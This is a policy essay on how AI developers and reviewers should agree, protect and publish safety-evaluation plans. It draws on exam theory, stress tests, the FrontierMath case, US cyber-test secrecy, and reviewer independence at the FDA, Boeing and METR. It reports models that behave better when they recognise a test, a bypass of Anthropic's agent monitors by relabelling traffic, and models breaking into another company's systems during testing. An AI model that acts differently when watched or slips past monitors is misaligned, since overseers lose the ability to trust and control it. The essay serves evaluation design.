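Suppose an exam covers 20 of 100 topics and students lose 10 points for each missed question. If the tested topics are secret, a student loses an average of 2 points for each topic skipped. A student who would give up 1 point to avoid learning a topic learns all 100 when the exam is secret and only 20 when the examiner announces them. A student who would give up 5 points learns nothing for a secret exam but learns the 20 announced topics. In a class with both kinds of student, secrecy produces more learning only if more than 20% of the class are the first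 kind. Lazear concludes that when learning takes students a lot of effort, examiners should announce exactly what they will test.

The same can happen with 100 kinds of harmful request that an AI model should refuse. If the reviewer names the 20 kinds it will try, the developer has a reason to work on those 20 and leave the rest. That might be acceptable in a school, because knowing 20 topics is better than knowing none, but refusing 20 kinds of request is much less useful against an attacker, who will look for one of the other 80.

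A reviewer who can hold up a release also has a much larger *K* than a teacher. If the developer loses 100 points for failing on a single kind of request, the threshold rises from 2 to 20, and the developer will fix even weaknesses that take a lot of work, without knowing which ones the reviewer will test. A reviewer with no power to delay anything may get a developer to do more by saying exactly what it wants.

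Two of the assumptions about students fit AI badly. The first is that studying one topic doesn't help with others. Training an AI model to refuse one kind of request often changes how it responds to other kinds, so training on the announced requests may also improve some of its other responses. The second is that every student who answers a question correctly has learnt the topic, which leaves out cheating.

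### Leaderboards and leaked questions

On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine a public ranking that companies want to top. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site had let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries.

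In its simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, people should prefer a model with that lead about 64% of the time. The researchers then entered their own models on the real site and found that even identical or nearly identical versions could gain an advantage this way. A company can therefore climb the ranking by picking its luckiest entry, without improving any model.

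Companies can also prepare models specifically for the site. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may be overfitted to the formats and subjects popular there, meaning they do better on those than on other tasks.

Contamination is a different problem, in which a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers collect so much text from the internet. The model may then reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out.

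How much this matters for safety depends on the test. On a test of dangerous abilities, leaked answers raise the score and make the model look more dangerous than it is. That could stop the developer from launching the model, but it won't lead a reviewer to approve a dangerous one. Familiar questions on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests make the model look safer than it is, so a reviewer with limited time should guard refusal tests more closely.

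### Models that recognise a test

Unlike Volkswagen's cars, which needed purpose-built software to detect a test, some AI models can tell when they are being tested although nobody set out to teach them this. They may behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls this evaluation awareness and treats it as a by-product of models' growing ability to reason about their situation. In Apollo's work with OpenAI, the o3 model acted covertly nearly twice as often when its reasoning did not mention being tested.

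This weakens any fixed test, even if the developer is honest. It matters most for tests of deception, where testers are looking for a model that behaves well only when observed. Apollo also expects it to become harder to detect as models become more capable.

Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have white-box access, to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and to test versions with fewer safeguards. Examining the model's internal activity is important because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. If a developer has its own tools for making a model less aware of testing, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should have equivalent ones.

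Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from this access, but the Volkswagen case supports its argument. Contag and colleagues read the engine software and found hundreds of potential defeat devices that ordinary exhaust tests had missed for years. A model's weights are far harder to read than engine software, so access would help less here, at least for now. Apollo suggests isolated facilities to protect the company's secrets. These take time to arrange, so the two sides would have to agree on them well before the model is ready.

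### Random draws, surprise variants and checks after release

A developer and a reviewer can agree on a family of tests without agreeing on the individual questions. For the template about attacks on water companies, they could agree on the types of network, the tools allowed and the range of difficulty, measured by how well human apprentices do. An independent party then builds 600 exercises that fit this description. The developer gets 100 for practice, and the reviewer draws 60 at random from the other 500 once the model is finished.

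The developer still knows months ahead which ability matters and where the limit is, so it has time to make real improvements, but it can't prepare for particular exercises. Drawing the exercises at random also makes the calculated 4.5% chance of wrongly passing a model more reliable, because that calculation assumed the 60 exercises were a fair sample of their kind. The disadvantage is having to write ten times as many exercises, though the reviewer could use the unseen ones for other developers.

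The practice set also helps the reviewer spot narrow preparation. Suppose, in a test of safeguards, a model gives harmful answers to two of 200 practice requests and to 16 of 200 new ones from the same family. A gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 1,000. The developer may have done nothing dishonest, but it has plainly fixed the model's answers to the practice requests without fixing the underlying weakness, so the reviewer should rely on the result from the new requests.

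A random draw doesn't help if all the tests in the family share a feature that real use lacks. Software that recognised the laboratory rollers, for example, could have defeated any sequence of speeds driven on them. The reviewer therefore also needs some surprise variants that change the setting, as the West Virginia researchers did by testing the cars on the road. The EPA told carmakers in September 2015 that it would add tests to look for defeat devices, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015).

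The plan should say from the start that the reviewer will run some variants. As with other tests added late, a bad result should lead to an investigation, not an automatic refusal.

Lazear's reasoning also helps to work out how many surprise checks are enough. A developer has no incentive to game a test if the chance of a check, times the chance that the check catches the gaming, times the penalty for being caught, is greater than the gain. Suppose gaming would bring a release forward by one month, getting caught would delay it by six, and a check catches half of all gaming. The reviewer would then have to check more than a third of the claims in the safety case.

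If the reviewer can check only a sixth of the developer's claims, spreading the checks evenly deters nobody. It would do better to announce that it will focus on a randomly chosen group of slightly under half the claims, and check just over a third of that group. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional crackdowns can be the best policy for police trying to minimise crime. But this leaves the developer free to game the claims outside the group. Such a gap is tolerable in policing speeding, but much less so in checking claims about biological weapons. The reviewer should check every claim about the most serious dangers, or make the penalty for gaming those claims much larger.

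After release, an AI developer can measure how often its safeguards fail in real use, much as regulators can use fuel meters in European cars to check laboratory figures. Díaz and colleagues recommend lowering a carmaker's future emissions targets in proportion to any growth in the gap between its laboratory and real-world figures. The same idea could work for AI. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of requests in the agreed test and to 3% of similar requests in use, the developer's next model would have to meet a limit three times as strict. The developer would therefore benefit less from a flattering test result.

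A fuel meter records every litre, however, while an AI developer counts only the failures it notices, and a clever attacker will try to go unnoticed. The rate of a very rare catastrophe can't be usefully measured until it is too late. Collecting the data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Europe's meters have been running since 2021, and carmakers are still fighting the correction for plug-in hybrids. A developer and a reviewer should therefore agree on the consequence of a gap before they know how large it is.

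## Publishing or withholding the plan

Deciding whether to publish the plan is separate from hiding the exercises from the developer, which a reviewer can do by drawing them at random once the model is finished. The developer already knows everything it has agreed to, so withholding the pass mark from the public won't stop the developer from aiming at it. Withholding the plan keeps it from attackers and competitors, but also from outsiders who might have noticed that the pass mark was too generous.

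### Six parts with different risks

The developer and the reviewer don't have to publish all of a plan or none of it. The invented plan for attacks on water companies divides like this:

| Part | Benefit of publishing | Risk of publishing | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: the model can't make a novice as dangerous as an apprentice | People can see what "safe" means here | Very little | On agreement |
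| Risk model: who attacks what, and how | Water engineers can point out routes the authors missed | A detailed route is a set of instructions | Outline on agreement, details only once harmless |
| Threshold: nine of 60 exercises | Neither side can quietly move it | Helps attackers judge which models are worth trying | On agreement |
| Kinds of test: hacking exercises, red team, repair drill | Specialists can spot a weak method | May reveal an unannounced product feature | By the day of release |
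| Test items: the exercises themselves | Others can check their quality | Gaming, leaks into training data, hazardous detail | After the reviewer retires them, if harmless |
| Scoring: attempts allowed, treatment of crashes | Stops a lenient reading of a bad result | An answer key can be as dangerous as the questions | Rules on agreement, answer key with the items |

Publishing the threshold does more than publishing any other part of the plan to stop either side from changing the standard after agreeing to it. But readers can learn almost nothing from "nine of 60" if the exercises are secret, because they could be trivial or nearly impossible. If the two sides also publish the novices' and apprentices' scores on the same exercises, outsiders can argue about whether the threshold is too high.

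Commercial details mostly need to stay secret only until the model is released. If the plan includes a test of how well the model operates laboratory robots, competitors can guess what the developer is about to sell, but after release they can see the product for themselves. Hazardous details may remain dangerous for years.

### The classified tests under Executive Order 14409

The US government has chosen to withhold almost everything about how it will test AI models' skill at cyber operations. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring that skill. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered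 frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models have reached it.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development would be covered. If it would be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. Under the order, none of this authorises a compulsory licence.

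On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. But an official told Axios that the government had no plans to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

Some of the framework leaked, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It calls for secure storage and detailed logs of who uses a model during the review. It refers to "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks without clearly defining either. Officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible, which is roughly the opposite of agreeing on plans early. A company could still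 ask earlier whether its model is covered, but without knowing the threshold it would have trouble preparing for the answer.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the US Freedom of Information Act. It wanted a quick answer because new models were already going through the review and the value of the records was "measured in weeks" (Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). It sued on 1 September. The first batch of records ran to 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

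On 30 October the government refused to release anything more from its search. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the refusal letter and its index. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order, and the other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

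### The government's reasons and the replies

The letter gives several grounds for withholding. Disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects some of the material. The lists of partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. For the framework and the draft order, the government also relies on an exemption for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

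There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed tests of offensive hacking could show criminals how to evaluate and improve their own systems. Companies can also fairly keep their customers' names private, and a developer may share more with a government that can keep a secret. One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft.

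These reasons apply less well to a seven-page document about procedure. An official implied in August that it was unclassified, yet in October the government withheld it partly on national security grounds. Both positions could be right if officials classified some of it later, or if the description of how the government stores models would help someone steal them. In either case, officials could black out those passages and publish the definitions, the deadlines and the rules for choosing partners. The government says in its letter that it cannot separate out anything fit for release.

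The secrecy also affects companies that the government wants to take part in its voluntary review. Semafor reported that firms that had not been briefed might stay out because they knew too little about it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) explains that smaller developers don't know whether their models are covered. They may also wonder how voluntary the review is, because the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

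Other critics care more about the quality of the tests. In AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim objects that the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are good or even relevant. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) thanks the president for his efforts on AI security and asks him to publish the framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch a mistake. On paper, the director shares the standard-setting with two other agencies and has to consult several officials when deciding which models qualify. That offers some protection, but all of them work for the same administration.

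The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's tests, but doesn't ask the government to publish them. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would keep the final decision, and the standards institute NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already work for the agencies they would be checking, so they are not very independent of the government. They could still notice a broken test, which the public can't do now.

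### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models secret

Bank regulators have argued about the same trade-off for more than a decade. Each year the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, publishes an imaginary recession, for example one in which unemployment rises to 10%. It then uses its own statistical models to estimate how much each large bank would lose. Banks with larger estimated losses have to hold more capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses). The Fed published the results afterwards, but for years it kept the full models secret.

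One of the Fed's two main worries was that banks that knew its models could move into assets whose risk the models underestimated, and so do better on the test without becoming safer. The other was that if every bank relied on the Fed's models instead of its own, they would all share the same blind spots and might fail together. In 2019 the Fed compromised by starting to publish more about how the models worked, along with estimated loss rates for groups of loans and for hypothetical portfolios. This showed banks roughly how the Fed would treat a type of loan without giving them the equations.

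Lazear's model of exams dealt with whether secrecy makes people prepare more widely or give up. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), by the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, adds that secrecy can deter banks from doing something useful because they fear failing a test they can't see.

Some invented figures show how this works. A bank is considering a set of sound but unusual loans. They will earn it $10 million if it passes the stress test and cost it $30 million if it fails and has to raise capital in a hurry. The bank doesn't know the model and puts its chance of failing at 30%. Its expected profit is

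0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

or a loss of $2 million, so it doesn't lend, although the loans would have been good for everyone. The regulator could publish the model, but then other banks would use it to find bad loans that pass. Or it could keep the model secret and make the test a little easier. If the chance of failing drops to 20%, the expected profit is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

and the bank lends.

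An easier test also passes more banks that should fail. Leitner and Williams find that partial disclosure can therefore still be better, for example when banks are strongly inclined to take risks or when a capital shortage does little damage. The case for secrecy is stronger when a shortage would do great damage.

A missed danger in a frontier model could cause extreme harm, which favours keeping the test items secret. But the economic model of stress tests suggests a drawback that AI reviewers might overlook. A developer that can't see the cyber tests may hold back a harmless tool for finding software bugs in case it counts against its AI model. The reviewer can reduce that fear by publishing the kinds of test and a few retired examples, much as the Fed did with its made-up portfolios. Secrecy may also lead a developer to decline a voluntary review, whereas a large American bank can't refuse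 its stress test.

The Fed has since become much more open about its stress-test models. Banking groups sued it in December 2024, arguing that it couldn't lawfully set capital requirements with models nobody had been able to comment on. In October 2025 the Fed published detailed documentation of the models and proposed to take public comments on major changes before using them. Michael Barr, one of its governors, voted against the proposal because he feared it would weaken the test. In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep the banks' existing stress-test requirements until 2027 so that it could take the comments into account.

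Barr's side can point to a precedent from before the 2008 crisis, when the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published its stress-test model in full. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by the economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, found that the regulator had left the model's equations unchanged for years while the mortgage market changed, and had assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both companies were still passing the test shortly before the government had to rescue them. The main fault was the outdated model, so publication didn't cause the failure by itself. But a regulator that has to consult everyone before each change will make fewer changes, and a test of frontier AI can go out of date in months.

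### FrontierMath and the developer's copy

The FrontierMath mathematics test shows what can go wrong when a test's creator doesn't disclose who has the questions. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 and kept most of the problems private to keep them out of training data. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved around 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

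Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open with its contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was preparing a separate set whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't have.

No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. OpenAI's own test in December had used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different set of problems. Any of these differences could explain why the April score was lower, though the drop looked suspicious. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had cheated, because they had no way to check a verbal promise.

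Epoch AI's separate set was the right remedy, because it allows the same comparison as scoring a model on both practice exercises and unseen ones. An evaluation plan should also include a public list of who paid for each test and who holds the questions and answers, which reveals nothing about the questions themselves. NIST seems to be keeping its questions private from the start. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency's new service will grade models on exclusive data.

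### Leaving the plan with a trusted body

The simplest way to keep a plan private but binding is to give a copy to a third organisation that the developer and the reviewer both trust. Both sign the plan, and the organisation records the date and stores it. After the tests, the organisation compares its copy with the plan they say they followed and reports any difference. *STREAM (ChemBio)* already gives developers credit for sharing their decision rule privately in this way.

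Depositing the plan with a third organisation proves to that organisation that the plan existed on the date of deposit and hasn't changed since. Everyone else has to trust the organisation's word. The organisation can vouch for the plan's quality only if it also has people who can judge it. Every extra copy is also something a spy could steal, and the Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about collecting sensitive details of models in government systems.

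Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a registry for human uplift studies that involves review as well as storage. Researchers would submit their plan to a national AI institute before recruiting anyone. Independent specialists would review the method and could ask for changes. The institute would then store the plan in a repository open to approved auditors but not to the public. After the study, the results would also go into a secure registry so that the institute could look for trends across companies.

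Agreeing a plan with reviewers, rather than only depositing it, adds an expert opinion on the method and makes it harder to withhold a study that turned out badly. Reporting in published research could be much better. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of whether AI helps people with harmful tasks, of which four don't say how many people took part and only one made its data available. But a registry can't show that the researchers followed the plan unless someone compares it with the raw records, and it can't reassure a person who distrusts the institute.

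### Publishing a fingerprint of the plan

A cryptographic hash lets the public check that a plan hasn't changed without trusting anyone to store it. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. The two sides would use it like this:

1. They agree the final text of the plan and attach a long random number *r*.
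2. They calculate *h* = *H*(*r*, plan), where *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. The result is 64 characters long.
3. They publish *h* somewhere with a reliable date, such as a public register or a newspaper.
4. When secrecy is no longer necessary, they publish the plan and *r*. Anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether the result is *h*.

The random number *r* stops people from guessing the plan and checking their guesses against the hash. Without *r*, an outsider who knew the whole plan except the limit on the 60 exercises could calculate the hash for every limit from 0 to 60 and see which one matched.

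A matching hash proves that this exact text existed when the hash was published. This protects the public against the developer and reviewers quietly relaxing the plan together. They can't easily deceive each other, because both have a copy. If they publish a new hash for every amendment, outsiders can also see how often the plan changed. They could then question a fourth version dated two days before the release, even without seeing its contents.

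A hash doesn't prove that there was only one plan. A developer acting alone could publish the hashes of ten plans, each with a different set of exercises, and later reveal whichever one its model had passed. If each plan had a 4.5% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model and the results were independent, at least one of the ten would pass it 37% of the time. A register should therefore accept only one plan per model and count it as a failed test if the developer never reveals the plan behind a hash.

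The method also depends on the hash function staying secure. In 2017 researchers produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. With the same ability, a developer could prepare a strict plan and a lenient one that share a hash, and later reveal either one. Publishing hashes from two unrelated functions makes this much harder. A hash also cannot show that the tests were sensible or that anyone ran them properly.

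The two sides can also hash each part of the plan separately, with its own random number. They could then reveal the threshold on the day of release and keep the exercises secret. If someone later complained that the exercises were too easy, the reviewer could reveal a few retired ones and prove that they had been in the plan from the start. The reviewer might choose exercises that make the plan look good, so someone else should pick which ones to reveal.

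### Publishing after a delay

Some information is sensitive only for a while. The Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, when they can no longer move markets but historians can still use them to see whose views were mistaken. Reviewers of AI models could likewise publish their test exercises once the exercises are too easy for current models and the weaknesses they exposed have been fixed.

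Delayed publication lets outsiders check the reviewer's judgement against what happened later. It doesn't help people who want to object before the release, and after a year the developer may have replaced the model several times. The promise to publish is also easy to break, so the plan should set the publication date and let the body that stores it publish without asking the developer or the reviewer again. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons may never be safe to publish.

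The NSA could use some of these methods without declassifying anything. It could publish a hash of its threshold now and let a few people with security clearance, such as congressional staff, open the document after each decision to confirm that the agency had applied the same threshold to every company. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to play companies off against one another. This check would reveal whether the agency had moved the threshold to favour one company, but not whether it had chosen the wrong threshold for all of them.

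## Keeping reviewers independent when they help write the plan

Some parts of an evaluation plan may have to stay secret for years, so the public has to rely on the reviewer's judgement. But a reviewer who has spent months writing the plan with the developer may find it hard to reject the plan or the model.

### Capture, self-review and dependence

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because officials may hope to work in the industry one day or hear its views so often that they adopt them.

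Two milder problems, self-review and dependence, can arise without capture. In self-review, people judge work they helped produce, as when the director of the NSA both helps set a classified threshold and decides which models meet it. Dependence means the reviewer needs something the developer could withdraw, such as money, access to its models or technical knowledge.

Agreeing a plan early can easily lead to self-review. If the developer adopts tests that the reviewer suggested, any fault in them is partly the reviewer's own, and most people are slow to look for their own mistakes and reluctant to announce them. Suppose the specialist who chose the 60 hacking exercises for the water-company plan learns, two weeks before release, that they are much harder than breaking into a real water company. A low score would then be very weak evidence that the model couldn't break into one. To say so,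 she has to admit that she approved a bad test and hold up the release. A colleague who had no part in choosing the exercises would only have to hold up the release.

A reviewer's dependence on the developer distorts a review only if the developer can end the arrangement and the reviewer fears that a harsh verdict would lead it to do so. Both conditions are realistic in today's voluntary evaluations. Planning together gives the reviewer more to lose, because learning one company's systems takes months and much of that knowledge can't be used elsewhere. A legal right of access would remove the developer's power to end the arrangement.

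Capture takes longer. Reviewers who work with the same developer on several models may come to like its staff and think about risk as they do, and their decisions may drift in its favour. But reviewers may also come to agree with a developer because it is right, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. One check would be to give the same evidence to qualified people who took no part in the planning and see whether they reach the same decision.

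A reviewer who is kept away until the model is finished, to protect their independence, may know too little to ask for the right evidence. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed them. Charnock and colleagues report that METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone writing an evaluation plan from the company's documents would probably not have asked for a test of the labels.

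Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which models broke into another company's systems during internal testing. Tests of a finished model could not have caught it because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluation, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. A reviewer kept at a distance is also more dependent on the developer in one way, because it has to accept the developer's description of what it can't see for itself.

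### The FDA's work with Biogen on aducanumab

In 2015 the American company Biogen began two phase 3 trials of aducanumab, an antibody targeting the amyloid plaques that build up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019, after an independent committee's analysis indicated that they were unlikely to meet their main goal.

Two months later, Biogen's head of research met the director of the FDA's neuroscience office at a conference and told him about findings from the stopped trials. The director suggested a formal meeting. By the summer, a joint working group of the FDA and Biogen was examining the data.

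*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, found that the two sides had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the following year, including more than 40 meetings of the working group. Congressional staff spent 18 months on the inquiry and read more than 500,000 pages, but they could not learn the true total because the FDA lacked a "clear record". They found 66 calls and email exchanges in the working group's subgroups alone that nobody had written up.

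In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside experts for advice. It normally writes its own briefing for such a panel, but this time it wrote one jointly with Biogen, which it had previously done only for cancer drugs with broad support. At one point FDA staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into the company's section. The FDA's own statisticians worried that the trial data were inconsistent, and the investigators found that the document didn't adequately represent such disagreements.

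No panel member voted to recommend ordinary approval. In April 2021 a council of the FDA's own experts also gave an unfavourable view. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval, which allows a company to rely on a surrogate measure, in this case the reduction in amyloid. It approved the drug in June. Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022) reports that nobody had presented accelerated approval to the outside panel as an option, and that several panel members resigned in protest.

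The FDA told Fortune (2022) that its job requires it to interact frequently with companies so that it has the information it needs. Its internal review found that its contacts with Biogen before the panel meeting were appropriate, but that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and the joint briefing had been a mistake.

This is a clear case of self-review. The FDA's neuroscience office had worked with Biogen on the data for more than a year, then helped Biogen write the document that a supposedly independent panel would rely on. It is less certain that this closeness caused the approval, because Alzheimer's patients had few treatments and the FDA may have wanted to give them one anyway.

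The case is also weaker evidence against advance agreement than it first appears, because the working group began after the trials had stopped. Under advance agreement, the two sides work closely together before there are results, when neither knows which interpretation would favour the company. If the FDA had held Biogen to its original plan, the new analysis could have justified another trial but not an approval. The FDA had a formal agreement with Amarin and still turned down its drug in 2015, because it no longer trusted the agreed surrogate. Its leniency towards Biogen followed informal collaboration, but two drugs are too few to establish a pattern.

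### Delegated checks on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS so that the MAX would feel to pilots like the previous 737 (Fortune, 2020).

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation of MCAS within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. Some of the FAA engineers responsible for certification didn't know about the change. It made the assumption about pilots matter much more, but the FAA did not re-examine that assumption before approving the aircraft in March 2017.

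The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to Good Morning America, the committee's majority staff found that Boeing had avoided presenting MCAS as a new system in order to escape closer scrutiny and extra pilot training.

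The committee called the FAA's reliance on Boeing employees for some of its checks "conflicted representation", because Boeing paid their salaries. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the committee also found that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest, which is closer to regulatory capture. The head of the FAA denied that the certification system was broken but said it could be improved.

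Boeing withheld information, and the FAA's specialists weren't involved enough in the design to notice. Agreeing the rules early seems to have mattered less. More contact between the specialists and Boeing's engineers might have helped, provided the FAA's managers had listened to the specialists.

The case does show how agreed checks can mislead. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, complained that Boeing and the FAA had both judged the certification "compliant", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Each item had passed, but the assumption behind one was false. An AI evaluation plan should therefore list the assumptions behind each test and require the developer to report any change that affects them. If the developer gives its model a new tool late in training, for example, someone outside the company should decide whether the old assumptions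 about attackers still hold.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Frontier AI companies are now bringing outside evaluators into their offices, partly so that they don't have to work at a distance. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one of the things an evaluator needs, so evaluators cannot hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks.

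Even a narrow power to redact can remove much of the evidence behind a reviewer's conclusions. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. According to the assessment, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

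The chair of a House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish operations, replied on 4 December. She refused to give the committee the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic doesn't always redact heavily. When METR reviewed its report on sabotage risks in March, there were five redactions, and METR (2026) thought that publishing the redacted text would have harmed the company somewhat without telling the public much more. But the November study dealt with how Anthropic does its research, where the best evidence of risk was also valuable to competitors. A rule against hiding unfavourable findings doesn't help when the evidence is a genuine trade secret. For such subjects, the two sides could agree before the study starts on a government institute that may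 read the full version.

METR's work also contains a small example of possible self-review. In May it recommended that Anthropic reword its staff surveys, ask more people and report other signs of AI progress. If Anthropic followed that advice, METR's later assessment relied partly on evidence METR had helped to design. The advice was still worth giving, because a reviewer that never commented on evidence in advance would keep receiving surveys with the same faults. In the same review, METR (2026) wrote that, on Anthropic's original evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR agreed only after considering later evidence, including its own tests.

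Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally be too conflicted to audit someone they had lived with or dated. To its credit, METR has been candid about its ties and about the redactions, but a less principled evaluator could accept the same terms and stay quiet.

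### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts its team but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors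 can ask to speak to other employees. This may not reassure an employee who wants to report a problem privately.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning and study some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives these conditions:

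- OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.
- Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.
- Transluce controls the text of its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

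The last condition is better than Anthropic's answer to the House of Commons, because a committee with authority over the company will see the evidence. But the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so it can't replace an outside reader.

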